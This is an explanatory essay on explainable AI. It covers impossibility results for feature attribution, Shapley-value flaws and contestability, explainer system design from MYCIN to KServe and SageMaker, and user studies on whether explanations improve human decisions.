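People often use a feature's attribution to predict what would happen if the feature changed. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) cites a clinical study that took Shapley values near zero to mean that a trial's entry rule had no effect on the survival results. The paper proves that such inferences can be no better than guessing.

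The theorem covers methods that are complete, meaning that the shares add up to the difference from the baseline, and linear, meaning that when a model simply adds up separate functions of each feature, each feature's share depends only on its own function. SHAP and integrated gradients are both. Consider two invented credit models that treat income differently, with straight lines between the points shown:

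| Income | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 52.5 | 57.5 |
| 30 | 55 | 55 |
| 35 | 57.5 | 52.5 |
| 40 | 60 | 60 |

An applicant earns 30 and the reference person earns 40. Under completeness, income's share must be −5 for both models, because both score the applicant 5 points below the reference person. But a small raise would increase the applicant's score under model A and reduce it under model B. The example also holds for models with more features because, by linearity, adding separate terms for debt and missed payments leaves income's share at −5.

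The proof does this for any share and any behaviour near the case, under two assumptions. First, the baseline must include cases outside the neighbourhood the user is asking about, so that the model has room to bend in between, as model B does between 35 and 40. Second, the type of model must be flexible enough to bend there. Neural networks are, but linear models aren't, so for linear models the shares do give the right direction.

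Suppose a rule uses only attributions to tell rising models from falling ones. If it correctly identifies every rising model at least 70 percent of the time, it correctly identifies some falling models at most 30 percent of the time, so a biased coin that lands on "rising" 70 percent of the time would do equally well.

This is a worst case, and a lender's training data might never produce anything like model B. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained ten neural networks on each of eight standard datasets and tested whether attributions could predict which way a feature should move, or whether the output was sensitive to it. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Plain slopes and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method worked well on images.

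The questions in those experiments were about the effects of small changes, mostly up to a tenth of a feature's range, which slopes measure. SHAP instead compares the case with a background group. The results don't show that this comparison is false, but they are another reason not to use SHAP to advise an applicant.

### When the deciding feature scores zero

In *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) argue that Shapley values can mislead even about the prediction being explained. They call a feature relevant if it belongs to some minimal set of features whose current values guarantee the output, whatever values the other features take. They found that exact Shapley values can rank irrelevant features above relevant ones.

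*Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) gives an example with two features, each either 0 or 1. If the first is 1, the output is 1. If the first is 0, the output is 1.5 when the second is 1 and −0.5 when the second is 0. In the case to be explained, both features are 1. The first guarantees the output by itself, so the second is irrelevant.

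The average output over all four combinations is 0.75. Fixing only the first feature at 1 moves the average to 1, fixing only the second moves it to 1.25, and fixing both moves it to 1. The first feature therefore adds 0.25 if it is fixed first and subtracts 0.25 if it is fixed second, so its Shapley value, the average of the two, is zero. The second feature adds 0.5 if it is fixed first and nothing if it is fixed second, so its Shapley value is 0.25.

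These numbers follow all of Shapley's rules. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) explains that a score of zero is required only for a feature that never changes the output, and the second feature does change it whenever the first is 0. *InstaSHAP* adds that a score of zero in one case doesn't mean the model ignores the feature, which an analyst can check by seeing whether the score varies across cases. That helps someone studying the whole model, but not a person who asks about one decision and sees a zero beside the feature that determined it.

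Létoffé and colleagues propose corrected scores that keep Shapley's averaging but change the value assigned to each set of features. A set has a value of 1 if it guarantees the output and 0 otherwise. In their example, the first feature then gets a score of 1 and the second gets 0. For the loan, suppose the only possible applicants are the eight combinations of the two applicants' features. Any two of the refused applicant's features then guarantee a refusal, but no single one does, so each of the three gets a score of 1/3. This is a fair account of the refusal, but it no longer shows that the missed payment took away more points than the low income.

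On 11 datasets, Létoffé and colleagues compared the top features under the corrected scores with those from the SHAP software, measuring overlap on a scale from 0 to 1. Their claim of "essentially no correlation" is too strong, because the average overlap was 0 for handwritten digits but 0.84 for a well-known dataset of iris flowers. For complex models, their method checks the guarantee only on a sample of cases, so it is no longer a guarantee.

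### Can an explanation prove that a decision was wrong?

A faithful explanation might not help someone challenge a decision. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, ask what a person can prove by combining an explanation with common sense. They count a loan decision as wrong if it differs from the one the lender would reach by applying its own threshold to the true probability of repayment.

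An applicant with an income of 30, debt of 45 percent and no missed payments scores 49 and is refused. A counterfactual shows that the applicant would have been approved with an income of 32. The applicant objects that two people this similar should get the same decision. Even if that is correct, it shows only that one of the two decisions is wrong, and it could be the approval.

Freiesleben and colleagues prove three results of this kind, each on the generous assumption that the person's common sense is right:

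| Explanation | Common-sense rule it conflicts with | What the conflict proves |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual | Similar people should get the same decision | A wrong decision somewhere nearby |
| LIME | More of a good thing should not hurt | A wrong probability somewhere nearby |
| Anchors | Certain facts are reason enough for a decision | A wrong decision somewhere nearby |

The Anchors method looks for conditions under which the output almost always stays the same. The LIME result is the weakest, because a probability can be wrong without changing any decision. The theorems also require technical conditions, such as a close enough fit for LIME. They do not cover SHAP, although Freiesleben and colleagues expect their conclusion to hold for other methods.

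They recommend other kinds of evidence. An applicant could prove that the file is wrong and have the lender run the model on the correct values. If the refused applicant's missed payment belongs to somebody with the same name, and the applicant's true income is 32, the lender's formula gives a score of 50 and the loan is approved. A lender could also train many equally good models. If 30 out of 100 would approve the applicant, and there is no reason to prefer the one in use, the chance that its decision is wrong is at least about 30 percent. Finally, the applicant could bring relevant facts that the model never considered.

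Requiring grounds to overturn a decision is a high standard, though. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) requires only a serious possibility of error, enough to make the lender review the case. A counterfactual that conflicts with common sense might meet that standard, especially if the conflict is glaring.

### Narrower questions

Bilodeau and colleagues propose deciding exactly what the user wants to know and then running the model to find out. An applicant who wonders whether a small raise would help needs one extra run, with an income of 31. Harder questions take more runs. The researchers estimate that testing whether a network reacts to a watermark of 10 pixels would take about 20,000 runs for a better than 90 percent chance of detecting a reaction, with no false alarms, provided that the output can't change faster than a known rate.

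*We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) proposes that the provider do this work and print the results with the explanation. Its card for a refused borrower gives the usual advice, to save 100 Deutschmarks, and then states how other changes would affect that advice. Saving more does no harm and housing makes no difference, but opening a checking account or changing jobs may mean the advice no longer works. A card for the applicant whom the lender advised to cut debt to 26.25 percent could add that a lower debt is also fine and that a second missed payment would lower the score to 43.5.

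Such a card answers the questions someone acting on the advice would have, and if the model were unstable, the card would be full of exceptions. But the provider has to work out the conditions correctly and report them honestly. The model behind Günther and colleagues' loan card was a decision tree. The conditions are easy to find for a decision tree, and a loan officer might have been able to read this one without a card.

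## How are the model, the explainer and the interface separated in a working system?

To explain a model's output to a loan officer, a lender needs the model, software that computes the explanation, and a screen that displays it. Engineers have been working out how to divide these jobs since the 1970s. The first designs came from expert systems, programs that apply rules collected from specialists.

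### Explanations from a trace

MYCIN, the program for diagnosing bloodstream infections, had a set of rules, a store of facts about medicine and the patient, and an interpreter that applied the rules to the facts. *Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, describes a further component, the explanation capability, which gave doctors access to the other three.

When MYCIN printed a question, the doctor could type WHY instead of answering. In one consultation, the 15th question was whether the patient had caught the infection in hospital. WHY displayed the rule that depended on the answer. The program had already established three properties of the organism, and if the infection came from outside the hospital, the rule would assign the organism to a particular family of bacteria with a certainty of 0.8. A second WHY displayed the next rule up, which depended on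 the family. HOW worked in the other direction, showing where a fact had come from. For one fact it printed a rule, and for another it printed "You said so" and the number of the question the doctor had answered.

These replies came from a record called the history tree, which listed the rules MYCIN had tried for each goal, whether each rule had succeeded, and if not, which condition had failed. The program could therefore explain why it had not reached a conclusion. For example, it ruled out streptococcus because the only rule that could have identified it required a round organism, and this one was rod-shaped.

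Scott and colleagues built the rules from 60 basic elements, and the software translated the rules themselves into English. If someone changed a rule, its explanation changed too. But the programmers had written their knowledge of how the interpreter worked into the explanation routines by hand, so anyone who changed the interpreter could have made the explanations false without noticing.

Even an accurate trace left out things that doctors wanted to know. MYCIN recommended combining the antibiotic carbenicillin with a second drug against one dangerous bacterium, but the rule didn't mention that the two drugs work better together. Wallis and Shortliffe, in *Customized Explanations Using Causal Knowledge*, give this as an example of a rule that leads to the right conclusion without containing the reason for it. Doctors also had to call up every rule to get an overview.

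Wallis and Shortliffe built a prototype that gave each medical concept a complexity score and let users rate their own expertise from 1 to 10. When a user at level 3 asked how an overactive parathyroid gland causes kidney stones, the system explained that it raises calcium in the blood, which causes the stones. If the user asked for more detail, the system raised the upper limit on complexity from 5 to 7 and added the breakdown of bone and the calcium in the urine. These scores are extra knowledge used only for explanations, not for diagnosis.

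### Explanation with its own knowledge

Swartout's *Explaining and Justifying Expert Consulting Programs* describes a similar problem with a program that advised doctors on doses of digitalis, a heart drug that is poisonous in excess. In 1979 medical students and fellows tried the program, and one asked why it recommended a temporary reduction. It could print the steps it had taken but could not explain why they were reasonable. It also printed its own record-keeping. For a patient with a thyroid condition, it reported adding the condition to one list and removing it from another in the same style as it reported setting the reduction factor to 0.67.

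Swartout compares a program that lacks the reasons for its steps to a recipe, since a cook can bake a cake without knowing what the baking powder is for. Programmers know the reasons when they write the code, but the code can run without including those reasons. They could store explanations as fixed text beside the code, but someone could then change one and forget to update the other.

Swartout's XPLAIN avoided this by having a computer write the advisory program. One part of XPLAIN held medical facts, such as that high calcium can cause a dangerous heart rhythm. Another held general principles, such as giving less of a drug to patients with a condition that makes its harmful effects worse. An automatic programmer used both to break the goal of administering digitalis into smaller and smaller steps until a computer could run them, and it saved the whole tree of steps. When a doctor asked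 for a reason, a text generator found the current step in the tree and printed the facts and the principle behind it.

These explanations were justifications in Tajouri and colleagues' sense, but it was harder for them to misrepresent how the program worked because the same knowledge had produced the code. The drawback was the work of writing that knowledge down, and XPLAIN covered only three of the conditions that make patients more sensitive to digitalis. In *Explanation as a Primary Task in Problem Solving*, Wick (1994) calls XPLAIN's explanations excellent but thinks they suit the engineers who build such systems better than the people who use them.

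Wick and Thompson (1992), in *Reconstructive expert system explanation*, made the same complaint about traces and separated explanation from reasoning much further. A second problem-solving program takes some elements of what the expert system did, adds other knowledge, such as textbook material, and works out a plausible path between them. Wick distinguishes this line of explanation from the system's line of reasoning. If the reasoning is too complicated for a particular user, the explanation can follow a simpler approach. Human experts do something similar, because they seldom remember every step they took.

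This deliberately gives up some faithfulness. That may be acceptable for a doctor who mainly wants to know whether a diagnosis is well supported, since a sound argument supports it even if the program used a different one. The refused borrower would be worse off, because a plausible account might name a factor that had no effect on the score. Wick also suggests using reconstruction to check the system, because trying to justify a rule the system learned from experience may reveal exceptions to it.

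### The DARPA programme

Models trained on data have no written rules to translate, so these designs did not carry over directly. DARPA, the US military research agency, planned its explainable AI programme in 2015 and ran it from 2017 to 2021. Gunning and Aha's diagram of its aim shows a new kind of learning process that produces an explainable model, and an explanation interface that connects this model to the user. Along with the label "cat", the user gets the reasons (fur, whiskers and claws) and a picture of a feature that the model detected.

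The diagram in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Gunning, 2016), a set of slides for prospective bidders, has no separate explainer. Gunning asks teams to develop the model and the interface as one system, so each team had to include specialists in both machine learning and human-computer interaction. Each team was expected to cost $800,000 to $2 million a year.

DARPA proposed three strategies for the model. The first, deep explanation, meant changing neural networks so that they learned features people could understand or generated explanations themselves. A team at Raytheon BBN, for example, matched individual neurons to concepts, so that the system could report that an object was a bicycle because it had two wheels and handlebars. The second was to improve interpretable models, such as rule lists and causal models. The third, model induction, treated any finished model as a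 black box and experimented on it to build an approximate, explainable version, as LIME does.

Eleven teams built systems, and a twelfth, led by the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition, studied the psychology of explanation. Five of the eleven worked only on data analysis, such as helping an intelligence analyst decide which flagged videos to pursue. Three worked only on autonomous systems, such as drones, and three worked on both.

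The team at the University of California, Los Angeles, divided its system into a performer and an explainer. The performer interprets a scene or plans a task and outputs a graph of objects, events and causes. The explainer infers what the user wants to know, finds the relevant part of the graph and replies in a dialogue. It can describe how the parts of the scene fit together, what a different action would have led to, or why the system selected the action it took. Both components use the same graph, so the explainer doesn't have to infer the performer's reasoning from outside. However, the graph depends on features from a neural network, which are harder to explain.

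The Oregon State University team worked on programs that play strategy games. A programmer writes most of the player by hand but leaves some choices open, and a neural network learns to make each of those choices. The team then trains a second network to represent each of these networks with a small number of features. The features have no names at first, so experts study and describe them. The descriptions make the explanations readable, but they are the experts' interpretations and may be wrong even when the features are accurate.

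The Texas A&M University team used a deep network to make predictions, then trained a simpler model to imitate the network and provide the explanations. Rudin's objection to simplified copies applies here.

Gunning, Vorm and colleagues (2021) reviewed the programme's results in *DARPA's Explainable AI (XAI) program*. The programme's managers and the head of its evaluation team helped write the review, so it is a self-assessment. About 12,700 people took part in the programme's user studies, which tested how well the explanations worked, but about 10,800 of them did so without supervision, for instance through an online job site.

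Gunning and colleagues found no universal solution, because different users need different explanations. A doctor would explain the same diagnosis differently to a colleague, a patient and a review board. They also report that the psychology team was supposed to turn theories of explanation into a computational model that predicted how good an explanation would be, and then test it against the other teams' results. This proved too ambitious, so the team produced descriptive models instead, which helped the other teams design their studies.

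The programme had assumed that making a model explainable tends to reduce its accuracy. Gunning and colleagues report some evidence that training a system to explain itself can instead improve its performance. A picture labelled "cat, because of the whiskers and claws" gives a network more to learn from than one labelled only "cat". They don't expect this to hold in every case. They also highlight a result from the University of California, Berkeley, where users trusted a system more when it accepted their advice than when it only gave explanations.

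DARPA had planned to test the teams on common problems in the second phase but let them use a variety of problems instead. As a result, the studies covered more kinds of task, but nobody can use them to rank the eleven designs. XAITK, the programme's online toolkit, collects the software and papers.

### One refused loan, step by step

Most companies start with a model they already have, and the software for running such models usually keeps the explainer separate. KServe is an open-source platform that makes trained models available over a network. Its *Data Plane* documentation lists three components: a predictor that runs the model, an explainer that computes explanations, and a transformer that converts data into and out of the form the model uses. Only the predictor is required. The TrustyAI toolkit adds LIME and SHAP to KServe, and in its tutorial *Saliency explanations with KServe*,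 the predictor and the explainer run as separate programs.

Suppose the lender uses a system like this. Its transformer subtracts 40 from income and 30 from debt before passing them to the model, so the refused applicant's file becomes −10, 15, 1. The model is on version seven, and the explainer computes Shapley values against the reference applicant.

| From | To | What crosses |
|---|---|---|
| Application form | Transformer | Income 30, debt 45, missed payments 1 |
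| Transformer | Predictor | −10, 15, 1 |
| Predictor | Store | Score 35, model version 7 |
| Store | Explainer | −10, 15, 1, model version 7, name of the baseline |
| Explainer | Predictor | Eight mixtures of the applicant and the baseline |
| Predictor | Explainer | 60, 55, 54, 52, 49, 47, 40, 35 |
| Explainer | Store | −5, −9, −11, starting score 60, method, baseline, model version 7 |
| Store | Interface | The shares, with readable names and the original values |

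The explainer uses only rows of numbers and the scores the model returns for them, not the model's formula. The interface doesn't need the formula either, but it needs the feature names. A sample reply in *程式碼範例*, a Chinese-language page of code examples from Amazon Web Services, contains a prediction and four attributions but no feature names, so the application that receives it has to know which attribution belongs to which feature. If a programmer swapped the first two columns in the lender's data and forgot to swap the names, the officer would read that income had lowered the applicant's score by 9 points and debt by 5.

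The system also has to keep the baseline's name with the shares, so that an officer who opens the file a year later can see which baseline was used.

Amazon's SageMaker Clarify hides most of these steps. According to AWS's *Online explainability with SageMaker Clarify*, the application sends one request, the explainer runs the model as often as necessary, and the prediction and attributions come back together. Clarify closed to new customers on 30 July 2026 and will get no new features, according to AWS's *Clarify availability change*, which names the open-source SHAP software as part of the replacement.

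### What the explainer costs

A lender without an explainer needs only the predictor, a transformer if the data require one, a store and a screen.

| | Without an explainer | With the explainer above |
|---|---|---|
| Rows the model scores | 1 per applicant | 8 per applicant for each baseline case |
| Delay | One run of the model | All the extra runs, plus the calculation |
| Stored for each applicant | Features, score, model version | The same, plus shares, starting score, baseline, method and settings |
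| Work after retraining | Test the new model | Also check the explainer, the baseline and the names |

Of the eight rows, the model has already scored the applicant, and the lender can save the reference applicant's score, so each explanation adds six new rows. If 1,000 people apply in a day and the lender refuses 400, the model scores 1,000 rows without explanations, 3,400 if the lender explains only the refusals, and 7,000 if it explains every decision. Clarify can make this choice automatically, because a customer can set it to switch explanations on or off for each record according to the model's output (AWS, *The EnableExplanations expression*).

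Real models have too many features to try every combination, so the explainer tries only a sample. The number of rows the model must score is then the number of baseline cases times the number of samples, according to AWS's *Synthetic dataset*. With 100 samples, one baseline case produces 100 rows and 50 produce 5,000. If the model took 2 milliseconds per row and scored one row at a time, 100 rows would take 0.2 seconds and 5,000 would take 10 seconds. Scoring many rows at once would take less time.

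In the product announcement *Amazon SageMaker Clarify now can provide near real-time explanations for ML predictions* (2022), AWS promised to reduce the wait for explanations from minutes to "seconds or less", but the actual time depends on the customer's model and settings. A ten-second delay would annoy an officer sitting with an applicant, but it wouldn't matter for a letter sent the next morning.

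Saving each explanation takes little storage when the model has three features. The lender could instead recompute the explanation when someone asks, but then it would have to keep every old model and baseline. Methods that draw random samples can give slightly different shares each time, so the lender would also have to record the seed, the number that makes the random draws repeatable. AWS's *Online Explainability* lists the seed among Clarify's settings, along with an option to express the shares in log odds. To interpret a stored share of −0.9, a reader has to know which scale the lender chose.

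Upkeep is probably the largest cost, and it is the easiest to leave out of a budget. Somebody has to choose the baseline and revise it as borrowers change. The sample code in AWS's *Create a SHAP Baseline for Models in Production* uses the average of the test data as the baseline. For the lender, that average could be a person with 0.3 missed payments. The same page describes regular monitoring for drift in the attributions. If the average size of debt's share doubled over six months while the model stayed the same, the lender would want to know whether applicants had more debt or a data feed had broken. Amazon has closed this monitoring service to new customers too.

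Adding an explainer can also break software that already works. AWS's *Invoke the endpoint* warns that replies from a service with an explainer have a format incompatible with the old one. Every program that reads the lender's scores would need an update, including those that don't use the explanations.

### What separation makes possible, and how it fails

With a separate explainer, the lender can replace LIME with SHAP without changing the model that approves loans. It can also explain a model that it bought and can't inspect. If the explainer crashes, the model can keep scoring applicants.

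Some of the best methods don't fit this arrangement. An engineer on Phabricator, the Wikimedia Foundation's task tracker, described a trial of TreeSHAP on KServe with a model that estimates the risk that other editors will undo an edit. TreeSHAP reads the decision trees directly, so the explainer had to load the whole model and became a second predictor that used a lot of computing resources. The engineer concluded that a black-box method would be better. Switching would mean giving up TreeSHAP's speed and exact results.

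Two copies of a model can also fall out of step. Suppose the lender retrains, and in the new version each thousand of income counts for 0.9 points instead of 0.5, and each missed payment subtracts 4 points on its own instead of 8. The refused applicant still scores 35:

60 + 0.9(−10) − 0.4(15) − 4(1) − 0.4(1)(15) = 35

The correct shares are now income −9, debt −9 and missed payment −7. An explainer with the old copy of the model would still report −5, −9 and −11. These also add up to −25, so checking the total would not reveal the error for this applicant, and the officer would read that the missed payment lowered the score the most when it lowered it the least. The check would catch the error for most other applicants. For example, someone with an income of 30, debt of 30 percent and no missed payments scores 51 under the new model, but the old copy's shares lead to 55.

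An explainer that sends its rows to the current predictor avoids this mistake, but it may still contain an outdated baseline or summary of the training data. The example in Seldon's *Model Explanations*, documentation for another serving platform, loads an income model and its explainer from separate files. The file names end in 0.23.2 and 0.5.2, and neither shows whether the explainer was made for that model.

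Transformers cause a different problem, because the explainer may work with features that the user has never seen. An officer cannot interpret the statement that a value of −10 lowered the score by 5. The lender can convert the number back, but categories are harder. Suppose the form asks whether the applicant is employed or self-employed, and the transformer turns the answer into two columns, each 0 or 1. The reference applicant is employed (1, 0) and the new applicant is self-employed (0, 1). An explainer that mixes column values from the two applicants will also run the model on someone who is both (1, 1) and someone who is neither (0, 0), and it will return two shares for a single question on the form.

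The lender can prevent this by making the mixtures before the transformer converts them. Each mixture then has one valid answer to the question, and the shares refer to what the applicant filled in. Mixtures can still contain unrealistic combinations of answers.

The invented rows can also contaminate the lender's records. KServe's *InferenceService Explainer* describes an explainer from Alibi, an open-source library, that generates many cases similar to the real one and sends them to the model server. If the lender counted every scored row as an application, the single refusal in the example would appear as eight applicants, four of them approved. The lender has to label these rows or send them to a separate copy of the model. Amazon's monitoring service uses a separate copy, which AWS calls a shadow endpoint, when it computes a baseline.

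These mismatches cannot arise when the explanation comes from the same calculation as the score. An additive model with pairs produces the score and the explanation in one run, and retraining updates both. The open-source toolkit InterpretML includes models of this kind, called explainable boosting machines. Captum, a library for neural networks built with PyTorch, is an intermediate case. It calculates integrated gradients after the prediction, but it needs access to the network's gradients, so it normally runs in the same program as the model.

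An explanation built into the system can still misrepresent how the model reached its output. One form of deep explanation that Gunning and Aha describe uses techniques from software that captions photographs. A second network learns to write explanations without identifying which features the first network used. It could learn to mention whiskers whenever a photograph shows a cat, even if the first network had relied on a sofa in the same photograph. A built-in explanation is also harder to correct, because changing it may mean retraining and retesting the model that makes the decisions.

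If a readable model predicts well enough from the lender's table of income, debt and missed payments, it is cheaper to run and has fewer ways to fail. A lender that buys its scores from another company may have to use a separate explainer. It should label every score and explanation with the model version, and the interface should display an explanation only when the two versions match.

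## Do people decide better with an explanation than with the output alone?

An explainer requires extra runs of the model, extra storage and regular upkeep. This might be worthwhile for the lender if loan officers made better decisions when they saw the shares than when they saw the score alone. Many researchers have tested whether explanations help in this way, usually by asking people to judge a set of cases, showing an explanation to only some of the people, and counting the correct answers.

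### Choosing the comparison

Gunning and Aha's plan for evaluating the DARPA programme had four conditions. People would use the new system with full explanations, with partial explanations or with none, or they would use a state-of-the-art system that could not explain its outputs. Suppose the lender tries this with its officers after replacing a black box with a readable model, and adds a group that gets no help:

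| What the officer gets | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| No help | 65% |
| The readable model's score | 75% |
| The same score and the largest share | 76% |
| The same score and all the shares | 76% |
| A score from the black box | 78% |

Officers who see the shares get the same score from the same model as officers who don't, so the 1-point improvement comes from the explanation. The partial explanation does just as well, so showing the smaller shares adds nothing. Without explanations, the black box is 3 points better than the readable model. The lender therefore lost 2 points on this measure by switching from the black box to the readable model, even with the explanations.

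If the lender compared the explained system only with officers working alone, it would correctly report a gain of 11 points, but 10 of those points would come from the score.

For *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*, Alufaisan, Marusich and colleagues recruited 300 people online. Half used census records to guess whether a person had a high income, and the other half used criminal defendants' records to guess whether the defendant would reoffend within two years. Within each half, 50 people worked alone, 50 saw a model's prediction, and 50 saw the prediction with an explanatory rule from the Anchors method. Everyone judged 50 cases and learned after each one whether they had been right.

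On the census records, people shown only a prediction and people shown a prediction with an explanation both did better than people working alone, but the two groups did not differ significantly from each other. On the criminal records, the three groups did not differ significantly. Alufaisan and colleagues point out that without the prediction-only group, they could reasonably have concluded from the census results that explanations improve decisions.

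The explanations also didn't help people know when to overrule the model. People followed it somewhat more often when it was right than when it was wrong, whether or not they saw a rule. Only 14 of the 200 people who saw the model's predictions were right more often than the model, and 10 of those 14 had seen no explanation.

### Pooling the experiments

Fifty people per group is too few to detect a small benefit, so it helps to combine many experiments in a meta-analysis. Researchers first put the results on a common scale by dividing the difference between two groups' average scores by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individual scores vary. In the experiment by Alufaisan and colleagues, people's accuracy had a standard deviation of about 11 percentage points, so an effect of 0.5 would be between 5 and 6 points and an effect of 0.1 about 1 point.

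Haag combined 33 studies from 27 articles in which people sorted cases into categories. Each study gave different kinds of help to different people, because someone who has already seen explanations may carry over what they learned. People given a prediction with an explanation performed 0.52 standard deviations better than people given no help, but only 0.09 standard deviations better than people given a prediction alone (95 percent confidence interval 0.01 to 0.16). An experiment would need about 1,900 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect that small.

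Even the 0.09 may be too high. Haag rated each study's risk of bias, considering, for example, whether the researchers said how they had assigned people to groups and whether they excluded some participants afterwards. In the 17 low-risk studies, which are the best evidence, the effect over a prediction alone was 0.05, which is not significantly different from zero. The effect was 0.28 in the high-risk studies. Without them, the overall effect falls to 0.07 and is no longer significant.

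Haag also compared three kinds of explanation with a prediction alone:

| Explanation | Effect | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Feature attribution | 0.11 | 0.02 to 0.19 |
| Similar or typical cases | 0.07 | −0.14 to 0.27 |
| Counterfactual | −0.02 | −0.26 to 0.21 |

Only feature attribution has an interval that excludes zero, but this doesn't show that it works better than the other two. The intervals overlap heavily, and the differences between the three types of explanation are not significant. The comparison also puts counterfactuals at a disadvantage, because they are usually meant to tell people how to get a different result, and none of these studies measured that.

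An earlier meta-analysis found nearly the same thing with much less data. *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues, 2022) covered nine articles. It estimated an effect of 0.59 compared with unaided people and 0.07, which was not significant, compared with a prediction alone. For some studies, Schemmer and colleagues counted confidence scores as explanations, whereas Haag counted them as part of the ordinary output, so the two meta-analyses measured slightly different effects. Schemmer and colleagues also estimated that, for the comparison with a prediction alone, a new study's true effect would probably fall between −0.59 and 0.74. Explanations may therefore help a lot in some settings and do harm in others, even though their average effect is near zero.

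A larger synthesis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) covered 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments on people working with AI. Roughly half involved an explanation, but Guo, Ustun and Hullman note in *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) that the explanations did not significantly improve decisions. On average, people and AI together also did worse than the better of the two alone.

### Following good and bad advice

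The average effect is small partly because explanations can make people follow a model more often whether it is right or wrong. In a 2021 study by Bansal, Wu and colleagues, people used a model's help to judge whether beer and book reviews were positive and to answer questions from a law school entrance test. The models were about as accurate as the participants, so that the two together had a fair chance of beating either alone. Combining them did help, but explanations did not add to the benefit. They mainly made people more likely to accept the model's answer, including when it was wrong.

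In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (2025; later version published in *Nature Medicine*, August 2026), Xu, Hu and colleagues asked 623 people without medical training to tell melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, from harmless moles. Each person judged 12 photographs with and without help from a model that was right about 10 of them. Everyone saw the model's prediction and confidence. Some also saw a Grad-CAM heatmap, similar photographs with the same label, or a written explanation from GPT-4V, a language model that can process images.

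| What people saw | Change in accuracy when the model was right | When it was wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence | +8.6 points | −14.6 points | +4.8 points |
| Heatmap as well | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar photographs as well | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Written explanation as well | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

People did best overall with the written explanations, although the overall differences are not significant. They also did worst with them when the model was wrong, and there the difference from the bare prediction was significant. Compared with the bare prediction, the written explanations raised scores by 4.8 points on the photographs the model got right and lowered them by 6.5 on the ones it got wrong, so their overall advantage depends on how often the model is right. If people reacted the same way to a worse model, the advantage would disappear once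 the model was right less than about 58 percent of the time.

GPT-4V wrote in support of whatever label a separate model had chosen, so its texts were closer to justifications than to explanations. When that model mistook a harmless but irregular mole for melanoma, GPT-4V pointed to the mole's uneven shape, which was really there. A person without training had little chance of spotting the error.

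Xu and colleagues also tested 153 primary care doctors on a harder task, naming the disease in a photograph from a wide range of possibilities. In the 2025 version, the prediction alone raised the doctors' accuracy by about 26 points and the written explanation by about 18, but this difference could easily be chance (p = 0.27). Zewe's statement in an MIT article, *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, that the clinicians did best with a prediction alone therefore needs qualifying. Zewe also writes that wrong advice did not mislead them, but they got only 11.5 percent of the diagnoses right on their own, so wrong advice could hardly make them do worse.

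Better evidence that expertise protects people comes from 320 medical students, who did the same task and relied on the model more than the doctors did. Even among the doctors, though, the share who were right only when the model was right rose by 19 percentage points when they saw the written explanation before making their own diagnosis.

If explanations expose a model's faults, they should help most when the model is badly wrong. Jabbour and colleagues tested this in 2023 with 457 hospital clinicians, who diagnosed patients with acute breathing failure from written case descriptions and chest X-rays. Some of the predictions they saw came from deliberately biased models, such as one that gave a high probability of pneumonia to anyone aged 80 or over. Half of the clinicians also saw heatmaps showing which parts of the X-ray had influenced the model.

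| Predictions from | Change in accuracy without heatmaps | With heatmaps |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

The changes are measured from 73 percent, the clinicians' accuracy without any model. The biased models' heatmaps highlighted parts of the X-ray unrelated to the diagnosis, which was a clue that the models were flawed. But showing the heatmaps recovered only about 2 of the 11 percentage points of accuracy lost, and that could have been chance. Heatmaps may not be enough for clinicians to spot a biased model if they don't know what a good heatmap looks like.

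### One experiment, several conclusions

The skin and X-ray studies took place outside normal work, but a field experiment at MIT Solve, which funds social enterprises, used a real competition. In *The Narrative AI Advantage?*, Lane, Boussioux and colleagues studied 72 experts and 156 other screeners who decided which of 48 proposals on health equity should advance. Some decided alone, some saw a pass-or-fail recommendation from the language model GPT-4, and some saw the recommendation with written reasons.

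This first version of the research, from 2024, is mostly about whether screeners followed the recommendations. Screeners were 9 percentage points more likely to fail a proposal when they had AI help, with or without reasons. When GPT-4 recommended failing a proposal on subjective grounds, screeners who saw its reasons followed the recommendation 12 percentage points more often than those who saw only the recommendation. On objective grounds, such as whether an application met a factual requirement, the reasons made no significant difference. Experts and other screeners responded similarly.

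The written reasons made people more likely to agree with GPT-4. *The Future of Decision-Making*, a summary from the Harvard Business School AI Institute, presents this as good news and calls the reasons "particularly effective". To find out whether people were right to agree, the researchers needed a separate measure of the proposals' quality, so they asked experts to grade all of them. One of the researchers explains this in *The Human-AI Oversight Paradox*, a podcast interview from ESSEC Knowledge.

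In *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (2025), which covers 3,002 decisions from the same experiment, Lane and colleagues report that screeners who saw GPT-4's recommendations, with or without its reasons, chose better than those who had no AI help. Adding the reasons made screeners follow GPT-4 more but did not improve their choices, and it may have led them to reject more of the promising but unconventional proposals.

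Wright (2026), in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, quotes the newest version as finding that recommendations improved decisions only when they came without reasons. According to Wright, screeners who saw the reasons were especially likely to follow mistaken advice to reject a proposal.

The title changed from an "advantage" to a "paradox" because the researchers switched from measuring agreement to measuring quality. The later conclusion is more useful, although it relies on the experts' grades, and experts can also be wrong about unconventional ideas. It applies most directly to language models that write persuasive reasons, since a loan officer looking at −5, −9 and −11 has much less to be persuaded by. GPT-4 produced its reasons by predicting text, just as it produced its recommendations, so the reasons were not a record of how it had reached those recommendations.

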